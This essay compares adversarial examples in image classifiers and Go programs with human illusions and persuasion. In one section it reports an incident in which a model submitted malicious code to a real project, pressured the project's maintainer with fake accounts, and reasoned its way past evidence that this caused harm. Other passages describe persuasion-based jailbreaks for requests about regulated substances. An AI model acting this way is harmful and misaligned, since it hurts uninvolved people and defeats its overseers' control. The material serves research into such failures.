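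A later study from the same laboratory, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), tested how selectively such changes work in six experiments with three monkeys. On the first day of each experiment, the researchers recorded the responses of neural sites, typically about ten, to ordinary photographs. Overnight, they fitted a network to those responses. The next day, they showed the monkeys new photographs, altered to raise the firing of chosen sites without affecting the others.

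In one experiment with 50 photographs and seven sites in monkeys' brains, researchers altered the photographs to raise firing at three of the sites in turn. Firing at the targeted sites rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 times its usual spread, while firing at the other sites hardly changed. The researchers judged the alterations nearly imperceptible. When they targeted arbitrary combinations of sites instead, the intended shift averaged 2.7 times the usual spread, about two and a half times the size of the side effects. The network had predicted larger shifts and fewer side effects than the researchers measured.

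These results make the brain's sensitivity to small, well-chosen image changes hard to dismiss. They also fit the idea that perception stays intact because the attack leaves most cells unaffected. But neither study tested what the monkeys thought the pictures showed. A cell responding as if its preferred object were present doesn't show that the animal misidentified the picture, and the reply that humans make similar errors depends on evidence of misidentification.

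### Why the choice of guide matters

Standard and adversarially trained networks can predict a brain's response to ordinary photographs equally well. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, asked whether the networks can also control that response equally well. Working at Harvard, independently of the laboratory that made the earlier recordings, they fitted a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to cells in the face-selective areas of two macaques. The two networks' prediction scores were nearly identical for many cells.

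The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps, ranging from changes meant to suppress a cell's firing to changes meant to increase it. The average correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.855 with the adversarially trained network and 0.470 with the standard one for the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 for the second. These averages cover only five cell sites per animal, but the gap is large in both. The adversarially trained network tended to alter the contours of faces, whereas the standard one relied more on local texture such as hair and fur.

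A larger evaluation by Prince and colleagues in 2026, which Reznik and colleagues cite, also found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, a conference abstract that discusses the evaluation, reports that networks which fail at control tend to make fine-grained changes that affect neurons less. It also reports that some of these networks can still predict which pictures made by other networks will work. A network can therefore respond to the features that drive a brain even when its gradient points mostly to other features. That would explain why standard networks can classify photographs well but be poor guides to changing people's answers.

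McNeal and Ratan Murty found a similar contrast using brain scans of people. They fitted networks to existing recordings of four people looking at 1,000 photographs, to predict the activity of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Then they altered photographs to change the predictions. A small change designed to alter one standard network's prediction usually had little effect on the others, although all of them predicted the original recordings about equally well. Changes designed with adversarially trained networks carried over better to other networks and looked meaningful. Those aimed at the face area made pictures more or less face-like. The study did not scan anyone viewing the altered photographs, so whether the human brain would respond as predicted remains to be tested.

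This is the problem of the green and "grue" emeralds again. Two networks can classify every ordinary photograph the same way but differ in their predictions about what would make a picture more like a face. Here, though, researchers can check those predictions against the responses of cells and people, and so far adversarially trained networks have done much better. When a picture of a dog is altered to raise such a network's "cat" score, people tend to see a cat too, which would be very unlikely if the network's concept had nothing to do with theirs.

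These experiments give no such support to standard networks, whose failures started the argument. The evidence is limited even for adversarially trained networks, because a network guiding the image changes needs to find only one way of turning "dog" into "cat" that also works on people. It can do that and still draw the boundary between the two in the wrong place elsewhere. Adversarially trained networks still classify pictures differently from people when the pictures are chosen to expose such differences.

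## Do networks differ from people more than people differ from one another?

People disagree with one another about pictures, so we should expect some disagreement between a person and any system that has the human concept. A network looks alien only if it differs from people more than people differ from one another. To judge that, we need to know how often networks make the same errors as each other, how often people do, and how often a network and a person give the same answer.

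### Why attacks carry over between networks

An attack built on one network often works on another that someone trained separately, with a different design and different photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this transfer to the photographs themselves. They call any number computed from a picture a feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

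average of y · f(x) > 0

and it is also robust if it stays useful under the worst permitted change δ:

average of [ the minimum over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.5, and a permitted change can move the feature by up to 0.8. The attacker can then lower the average to −0.3, so the feature is useful but not robust. Standard training rewards a network for relying on it anyway, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts labels.

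In their main experiment, the one with birds relabelled as bicycles, a new network learned only from altered pictures with the attacker's labels and then had to classify ordinary ones. In one version they chose each wrong label at random, so what people see in a picture had almost nothing to do with its label. In the other, they gave every picture of a class the same wrong label, so all the cats might become "deer". A network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero.

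| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the attack may leave slight visible traces of the new class, and Gabriel Goh found that these traces can account for a small part of the accuracy. Accuracy is lower with fixed labels, but the result is more convincing because the visible content points to the wrong answer.

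If two networks learn the same faint features, a change to those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned the most from those pictures were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original network.

Some attacks don't work this way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish attacks that change predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of trained weights. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and checked whether the attack changed the copies' answers too. They also randomly flipped, cropped and recoloured attacked pictures, as in the network's training. Pictures from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's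 label 95% of the time, while those designed not to fool other networks went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. Attacks limited to very small changes produced many bugs, while those allowed larger changes mostly altered features. The researchers think there is no sharp line between the two kinds.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether untargeted attacks built on four small networks transfer to eight larger ones, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. Attacks built on standard networks reduced the accuracy of other standard networks to 32.9%, while attacks built on adversarially trained networks reduced the accuracy of other adversarially trained networks to 13.2%. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that an untargeted attack with this limit may succeed by spoiling the picture, and two networks can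 both misread a spoiled picture without sharing any particular weakness. Attacks built on adversarially trained networks also tend to produce changes that people can recognise, so some of these pictures may really have changed their content, but Awad and colleagues did not show them to people.

### Real features that people ignore

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". A tail is no more natural to a classifier than a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well, and the pattern seems illegitimate only by people's standard of similarity. On this view, the network uses different evidence from people to identify the same category.

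In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question the strength of the evidence. They made one set of pictures that kept only the robust features a classifier uses and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, by learning from labels, matching different views of one picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. A simple classifier trained on top of each network measured what the network had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave with every training method. Non-robust features kept only 31% with the worst method. Both sets came from networks trained on labels, so the source of the features can't by itself explain why only the robust ones worked well across methods. Non-robust features may therefore be closer to shortcuts that suit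 one way of learning than to general facts about objects such as cats.

Even if the patterns are good evidence, the network's concept may still be alien. One birdwatcher may identify a warbler by its song and another by its plumage, but they have the same concept because each treats the other's evidence as relevant. A hidden loudspeaker playing the song may fool the first birdwatcher, but only until they see it. A standard network, by contrast, receives the whole picture of the panda and still labels it "gibbon" because the faint patterns changed.

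A standard network's concept can be both differently selected and alien, at least near pictures where faint patterns outweigh everything people see. It is differently selected because the network's training did not specify which evidence should win when two kinds conflict. It is alien if its boundary differs from every person's, even when the difference has an ordinary cause.

### How widely people share their illusions

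If an illusion fooled people in some societies but not others, human vision would vary a great deal, and a network that sees differently might count as one more variant. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues reported such variation after showing twelve drawings of the Müller-Lyer lines to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. Students in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see one. Segall's team suggested that people learn the illusion from rooms and buildings with square corners.

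Amir and Firestone's evidence from fish and from people born blind also counts against this explanation, and they argue that the original data are weak. Two of the three groups with the smallest illusion, labourers at a gold mine near Johannesburg and the Bété of Ivory Coast, fit the theory badly. The Bété lived among a moderate number of square corners. The original researchers also discarded many participants, more than half in some samples. They excluded some people for choosing the illusory answer every time, and with everyone included the Zulu sample came closer to the Western ones. An earlier study, by W. H. R. Rivers in 1905, found the strongest illusion among forest-dwelling Uralis and Sholagas in India, ahead of English participants.

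The illusion also works by touch. In one experiment, blindfolded people traced raised versions of the two figures. The line that felt shorter had to be about 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal, which is almost the same difference as by sight.

The dispute over culture and vision continues, though. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports how people saw the Coffer illusion, a pattern that can look like rectangles or circles. Among participants from the United States and Britain, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, 96% saw only circles or saw them first.

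Two groups can hardly differ more than that, and, as with the photograph of the dress, both plainly share the concepts involved. But the pattern contains both shapes, so neither group is seeing something that isn't there. It is more like the duck-rabbit drawing than the panda image that a network labels a gibbon. The Müller-Lyer lines are a better guide to how people share errors, and I find the case that susceptibility to them is widespread stronger than the case that it is a local habit.

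### A thousand pictures that divide networks

Reznik and colleagues measured how much networks disagree with people and how much people disagree with one another, using the same pictures for both. These were pictures that pairs of adversarially trained networks classify differently. Earlier researchers had searched for such pictures pixel by pixel. When both networks were adversarially trained, people often saw no object in the results. Such pictures make a poor test because nobody trains a classifier to output "no object here".

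To avoid this, the researchers searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce after training on ImageNet photographs. The generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the search adjusted 130 of those numbers. For two networks f and g and two classes, say lion and container ship, it looked for the picture x that maximised

log f(lion | x) + log g(container ship | x)

The sum is high only if the first network's confidence in "lion" and the second's confidence in "ship" are both high. The search ran for up to 500 rounds, trying 22 variations in each and keeping what worked.

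Four adversarially trained networks make six pairs, and eight classes make 56 ordered pairs of labels. Three pictures for each combination make 1,008 in total. Ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two labels with no time limit and marked their choice as certain, hesitating or a guess.

The human agreement ceiling is higher than the rate at which two people agree. Suppose seven of ten people say a picture shows a lion and three say it shows a golden retriever. Predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other nine gives "lion" every time, which is right for seven of the ten. No single prediction for that picture could do better. Two people picked at random agree less often, in 24 of the 45 possible pairs, or 53%. A perfect model of the average person should therefore reach the ceiling, but a network only has to agree with people as often as they agree with each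 other to pass as an ordinary member of the group.

| Comparison | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks with individual people | Those made using that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks with individual people | Those made using the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other adversarially trained networks with individual people | All | 67.3% on average (60.7% to 73.2%) |
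| The 17 networks with one another | All | 67.2% |
| People with one another | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people with the tenth | All | 85.9% |

On the pictures made to divide them, the four networks had to match people's answers 50% of the time on average, but any one network could have matched them much more often. Reznik and colleagues simulated people who answered as one of the networks would, with as much variation as real people show. That network matched the simulated people about 86% of the time, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real experiment, no network matched people much better than the others did, even on pictures that all ten people classified alike or when people said they were certain.

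### Why the 17 other networks give a fairer comparison

The search targeted only the networks, so the first row of the table compares networks at their worst with people under ordinary conditions. The 17 other networks were not used to make or choose the pictures, so neither they nor the people were targets. These networks still agreed with people 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another, give or take about two points.

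Part of the gap may still come from the choice of pictures. The 17 networks come from the same leaderboard as two of the original four, and all were trained for the same kind of robustness. Pictures on which two such networks disagree are probably ones that similar networks also get wrong. People would look less consistent too if the pictures were chosen to divide them.

The participants were also rather alike, since all of them lived in the United States, were between 18 and 50, and spoke English as their first language. Given the Coffer result, the 81% agreement may not hold for people everywhere. But to close the 14-point gap, people from different cultures would have to disagree about most of the pictures, which seems unlikely when the eight classes include lions, frogs and race cars.

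Reznik and colleagues conclude that these networks would be highly atypical if we counted them as members of the participants' population. They leave open whether individual people have weaknesses of their own like those the search exposed in the four networks. Their results also cover only one definition of robustness, an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Under that definition, neither accuracy under attack nor size was reliably related to agreement with human answers among the 17 networks.

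### Pictures that match only inside one network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for pictures that look different to people but the same to a network, the reverse of adversarial examples. Metamers are physically different things that a system cannot tell apart. People have them too. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to match a pure yellow, though an instrument that measures wavelengths would easily distinguish the two.

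To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded its internal activity at one stage of processing a photograph. They then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The later stages treat the two pictures alike, so the network gives both the same label. If people ignored the same differences between pictures as the network does, they should at least recognise the object in the new picture.

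Around 20 people took part in each experiment and chose among 16 categories. They recognised the metamers from early stages, which still resembled the photographs. They did little better than chance on metamers from the last stages of ten standard networks, and many of these pictures looked like noise. The results were much the same for networks that had learned without labels and for networks trained to recognise spoken words.

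Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though never as easy as photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not produce the same improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers.

Feather and colleagues then gave each network's metamers to the other networks, which, like people, mostly failed to recognise them. Across 219 network stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, and in this test people responded to its metamers much as another network would.

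Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for pictures that differed as much as possible from a starting picture but kept a network's response for, say, "cup" nearly the same. They could measure the difference in pixels or at a deeper stage of the network. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximizing it at a deep stage produced changes such as a new viewpoint.

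Twenty-five people were better at naming pictures from a network adversarially trained under an L2 budget than those from a standard network, but this advantage shrank at deeper stages. This kind of adversarial training seems to bring a network closer to people in which changes of brightness it ignores, but less so in which changes of viewpoint it ignores. The pattern may not hold for every kind of adversarial training. Other networks could recognise pictures from a network trained under an L-infinity budget at every depth, but that test did not use human judges.

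### Private errors and shared ones

If standard training gave all networks the same alien concept of a cat, they should agree with each other about cats and disagree with us. The metamers don't fit this prediction, and neither does the 67.2% agreement among the 17 networks, which is no higher than their agreement with people.

A rough calculation shows how far their errors are private. Suppose each picture has one popular human answer and everyone's departures from it are independent. The 81.3% agreement between people then implies that each person gives the popular answer about 90% of the time, and the 67.3% implies that each network gives it about 72% of the time. Two such networks would agree on

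0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60

of the pictures. The actual figure is 7 points higher. Some errors may therefore be common to many networks, although the surplus could also arise because some pictures are easier than others for every network.

Pooling the networks' answers would help separate these explanations. If their errors were independent, the majority of the 17 networks would give the popular human answer about 98% of the time. If the majority gave it much less often, the networks would be differing from people in the same way. Reznik and colleagues have published the data, so anyone could check this.

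Errors that only one network makes give the human-error reply some support. They suggest that each network has learned the same category approximately, in its own way, much as one network separated two spheres with a slightly wrong ellipsoid. The faint features that Ilyas and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with the reply, because networks share them and they hardly affect people's answers.

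A defender of networks could add that each person may have private blind spots too. Feather and colleagues respond that several changes to training and design greatly reduced their networks' private invariances, so a recognition system need not have so many. That makes it less likely that people have them on the same scale, but it only shows what is possible, and nobody has measured private invariances in a brain.

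These results do not bear on whether a fragile system can have a human concept. They do count against the claim that networks are no worse than people, since even the networks that nobody targeted differed more from people than people differed from one another. The claim that networks and people fail in the same way is better supported for some networks than for others.

### What a shared preference for shape adds

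Standard networks tend to recognize objects by texture, while people rely on shape, so a network that prefers shape should be more likely to have human concepts. Reznik and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos on classifiers built from text-to-image generators. Such a classifier picks the label whose description best accounts for the picture. These classifiers preferred shape much as people do, came close to human accuracy on unusual pictures and made errors that corresponded strongly to people's.

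Similar errors are better evidence than similar accuracy. Two observers who each get 80% of pictures right will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). If their results match much more often than that, they probably find the same pictures hard, perhaps for the same reasons. The same-kind claim needs this sort of evidence, which is more specific than the observation that everybody makes mistakes.

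A preference for shape isn't enough to make a network perceive images as people do. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on pictures with scrambled textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. People found these networks' metamers just as unrecognisable as those of ordinary networks. So a network can weigh shape against texture as people do and still treat noise as equivalent to a photograph.

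Classifiers built from generators may differ from ordinary ones in more than their preference for shape, because they have to account for the whole picture, not just what separates one label from another. On small pictures of digits and objects, related classifiers were better than ordinary ones at predicting people's answers to pictures designed to cause disagreement. Reznik and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown whether this holds for photographs on the scale of ImageNet.

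## Do people and AI systems fall for the same tricks outside vision?

A tenant pays a deposit on a flat to someone who doesn't own it. The tenant knows what fraud is, and would call the deal a fraud at once if told who owned the flat. Most swindles work this way. The victim applies a sound concept to false facts, so the swindle shows little about what the victim's concepts are like.

People can also do wrong when they know the facts. In an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963, a researcher told 40 men to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Twenty-six continued to the highest setting, though many trembled, sweated and protested. They seem to have judged the act much as anyone would, but done it under pressure.

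A harmful act can therefore come from several kinds of failure, each with its own remedy.

| What failed | Example | What should put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Someone thinks a lie isn't dishonest if nobody finds out | Redrawing the category |
| Evidence | The tenant believes the seller owns the flat | True information |
| Motive | A clerk knows the deal is a fraud but signs because the boss insists | A stronger reason to refuse |
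| Attention | A clerk signs a stack of contracts without reading them | A reminder to look |

When an image classifier mislabels a panda, the failure is almost always in how it applies the concept, because it receives every pixel and has no competing motive or time pressure. Extending the reply from human illusions to manipulation adds many examples of human error, but most of them concern evidence, motive or attention. They help show whether such errors reveal different concepts only if the manipulation changes what people count as honest or harmful. Likewise, a language model that does something harmful may have an ordinary concept of harm.

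### A model that called its own attack harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left its internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

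During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

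With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The correct answers count against the idea that the model lacked the concept, at least in a crude sense, since it could recognise harm to a real person when asked. They also count against a simple lack of evidence, because the information that corrected the answers did not change the behaviour. That leaves motive and attention, and there are signs of both. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the other runs, the models apparently never considered it. The explicit prohibition also reduced the attacks far more than the 16 additions had, which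 suggests that the model's conduct depended more on what it was allowed to do than on who would be hurt.

Motives can also distort reasoning about evidence. Mythos 5 often noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, and if the file is about equally likely either way, it shouldn't change the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 produced them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is a little less striking given that the maintainer really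 was human, because bad arguments for that true conclusion would have been easier to overlook.

Anthropic found much the same two faults in a separate set of incidents. It called them "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the model was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct as Mythos 5. All seven models in the comparison consistently answered that the attack would cause harm, but six of them frequently attacked anyway. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

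AI models can behave similarly for different reasons. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. Opus 5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack harmful or out of scope, according to its written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles.

One could object that correct answers to questions don't show that a model has the concept of harm in the sense that matters. On the view that what a system means depends on how it is disposed to respond, the "harm" in its answers and whatever guides its actions may be two different things. We don't usually say this of people who act against their own judgement, partly because their judgement still has some effect on what they do. In later versions of Milgram's experiment, obedience fell to 40% when the victim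 sat in the same room, and to 30% when the participant had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. The added information about the maintainer changed Mythos 5's answers but not its rate of attack. The comparison is loose, since one experiment varied how close the victim was and the other varied what the model had read, but it suggests that "judged rightly and complied" may be too generous a description of the model.

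Järviniemi and colleagues offer a more modest explanation: alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The pressure on Mythos 5 came from the task rather than from anyone trying to persuade it, so this is evidence about how a model's conduct can differ from its judgement, but not yet about manipulation.

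### How far can people be steered?

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan came close to running a surrogate attack on human choices. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network, and used the adversary on real people.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, either of which might give a reward. Before each round, an adversary set which options would give one, with the constraint that both had to do so equally often over the whole game. People saw only the result of the option they picked, so the adversary could steer them toward a target option by placing the other option's rewards in rounds when they were unlikely to choose it. People chose the target about 70% of the time. In a second experiment,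 an adversary arranged a sequence of signals so that people more often responded when they should have held back. In a third, an adversary steered how people invested money with a partner.

By the calculation used earlier for the omelettes, the adversary would get 70% if it determined 40% of the choices and the rest were coin tosses. The corresponding figure for the faintest changes to pictures was 4%. People are evidently much easier to steer through what they learn from experience than through changes to a photograph's pixels. But the adversary steered them by controlling the evidence. Someone who concludes from a rigged sample that the left-hand option brings more reward has a sound concept of reward and has reasoned sensibly from what they saw.

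Conversations with AI systems can change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations moved people's agreement by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy did so by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had much less effect.

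The models persuaded largely by making many factual claims, which is again manipulation through evidence, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Effects on votes may be smaller where opinions are already firm. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* that a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters moved by about 10 points.

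A shift of 9 points is large for political persuasion, but it differs from an adversarial example in two ways besides size. Most of the 707 issues have no known right answer, so a person who changes their mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake. People could also read the arguments, doubt them and check them, whereas the pattern added to the panda image contains no reasons for the label "gibbon" that anyone could assess.

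### The same persuasion, tried on models

Some persuasion techniques that work on people also work on language models. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of influence popularized by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as deferring to authority and staying consistent with an earlier commitment. In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small model of the time, using these principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from about a third to 72%.

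Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) followed this with a stricter test in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They used three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they compared prompts that used the principle with controls of similar length and tone that left it out. They ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model rated the replies, and two people checked its ratings.

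| Principle | What it appeals to | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier step | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What others do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | Expert standing | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A closing opportunity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to return | 24% | 31% |
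| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, though the increase was too small to be reliable in two of the 21 combinations. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the results depended heavily on how they worded each prompt.

The choice of requests made persuasion easier to detect. The researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, much as Elsayed and colleagues showed images of cats and dogs so briefly that people were already making mistakes. A small influence changes more answers when those answers are uncertain to begin with. Going from 35.3% to 51.3% nearly doubles the odds of compliance, but the same change in odds would raise a 1% compliance rate only to about 2%.

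This is the best evidence outside vision that people and AI systems are fragile in the same way, but it has two limitations. First, Meincke and colleagues did not test people on matching requests, so they show that the same kinds of appeal work on both, but not that they work to a similar degree or on the same occasions. Second, the effect probably comes from training, which makes it less informative. The models learned from human writing, in which people defer to experts and do favours for their own group, and further training rewarded them for being agreeable. A model could therefore reproduce the human response to flattery much as a vision-language model can reproduce what people write about the Müller-Lyer lines. The shared vulnerability is real whatever its origin, but we would expect imitation to produce it with or without a shared concept of harm.

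The experiment also doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. A model that complies after an appeal to authority may have taken the authority as evidence that the request was legitimate, or it may have classed the request as harmful and complied anyway. The researchers saw some models comment on the persuasion in their reasoning. Asking each model separately whether the request was harmful, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, would help distinguish these cases.

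Models have also responded to text that no one would use to persuade a person. Since 2023, researchers have found strings of characters that look like gibberish to people but led chat models to comply with requests they normally refused. Some strings found on one model also worked on others. These strings resemble adversarial examples much more closely than flattery does, because they give a human reader no reason to comply. They don't necessarily reveal an alien concept of harm, though, since a string might stop a model from refusing without changing what it counts as harmful.

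By 2026 this kind of weakness had become harder to exploit in the leading models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that disguised prompts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while a single attempt at ordinary persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Disguised prompts are not the same as meaningless strings, however, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. The models' remaining weaknesses therefore now look somewhat more like ours, but the strange ones may not be gone.

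### A champion that loses to a bad player

The board game Go removes most of these complications. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board, so neither can be misinformed about the position. A Go program's only aim is to win. If it makes a disastrous move, the most likely cause is that it misjudged the position.

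Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such misjudgements in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for how it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

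An early version of the adversary won on a near-technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too soon. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too soon, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the corrected program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helped less than one might expect. Researchers measure a program's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

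| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, already far stronger than any person | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits, over an hour per move on a good home computer | 72% of 50 |

The adversary is a bad Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but human amateurs beat it because they can see that the ring is about to be captured.

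The adversary did not transfer well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The weakness transferred much better once a person had understood it. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo player online. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people used the trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several more programs. An automatic test can therefore show poor transfer even when many systems share the weakness.

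### Attempts to repair the programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used 4,096 search visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo's continued training and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a self-attention network, in case the fault lay in the small filters of KataGo's convolutional network.

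| Defended program | Result of the new attack | Program's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Lost 65% of games | 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Lost 56% | 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost 81% | 512 visits |
| New program with a vision transformer | Lost 78% | 65,536 visits |

All four attacks in the table used rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An attack using this trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

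The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, although a different attacker still won 42% at 65,536. If KataGo trained far more on such positions, exploiting it might take too much computation to be practical. No later defence seems to have resolved this by the end of 2026.

### Is KataGo's concept of a safe group alien?

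KataGo is far better than any person at judging ordinary groups of stones, but it misjudges some rings that an amateur reads correctly. By the definition used for images, its concept of a safe group is alien at least for those rings, because it separates safe groups from unsafe ones differently than people do there. This conclusion is more certain than it was for many of the altered pictures, because the rules of Go, rather than anyone's interpretation, determine whether the ring is captured.

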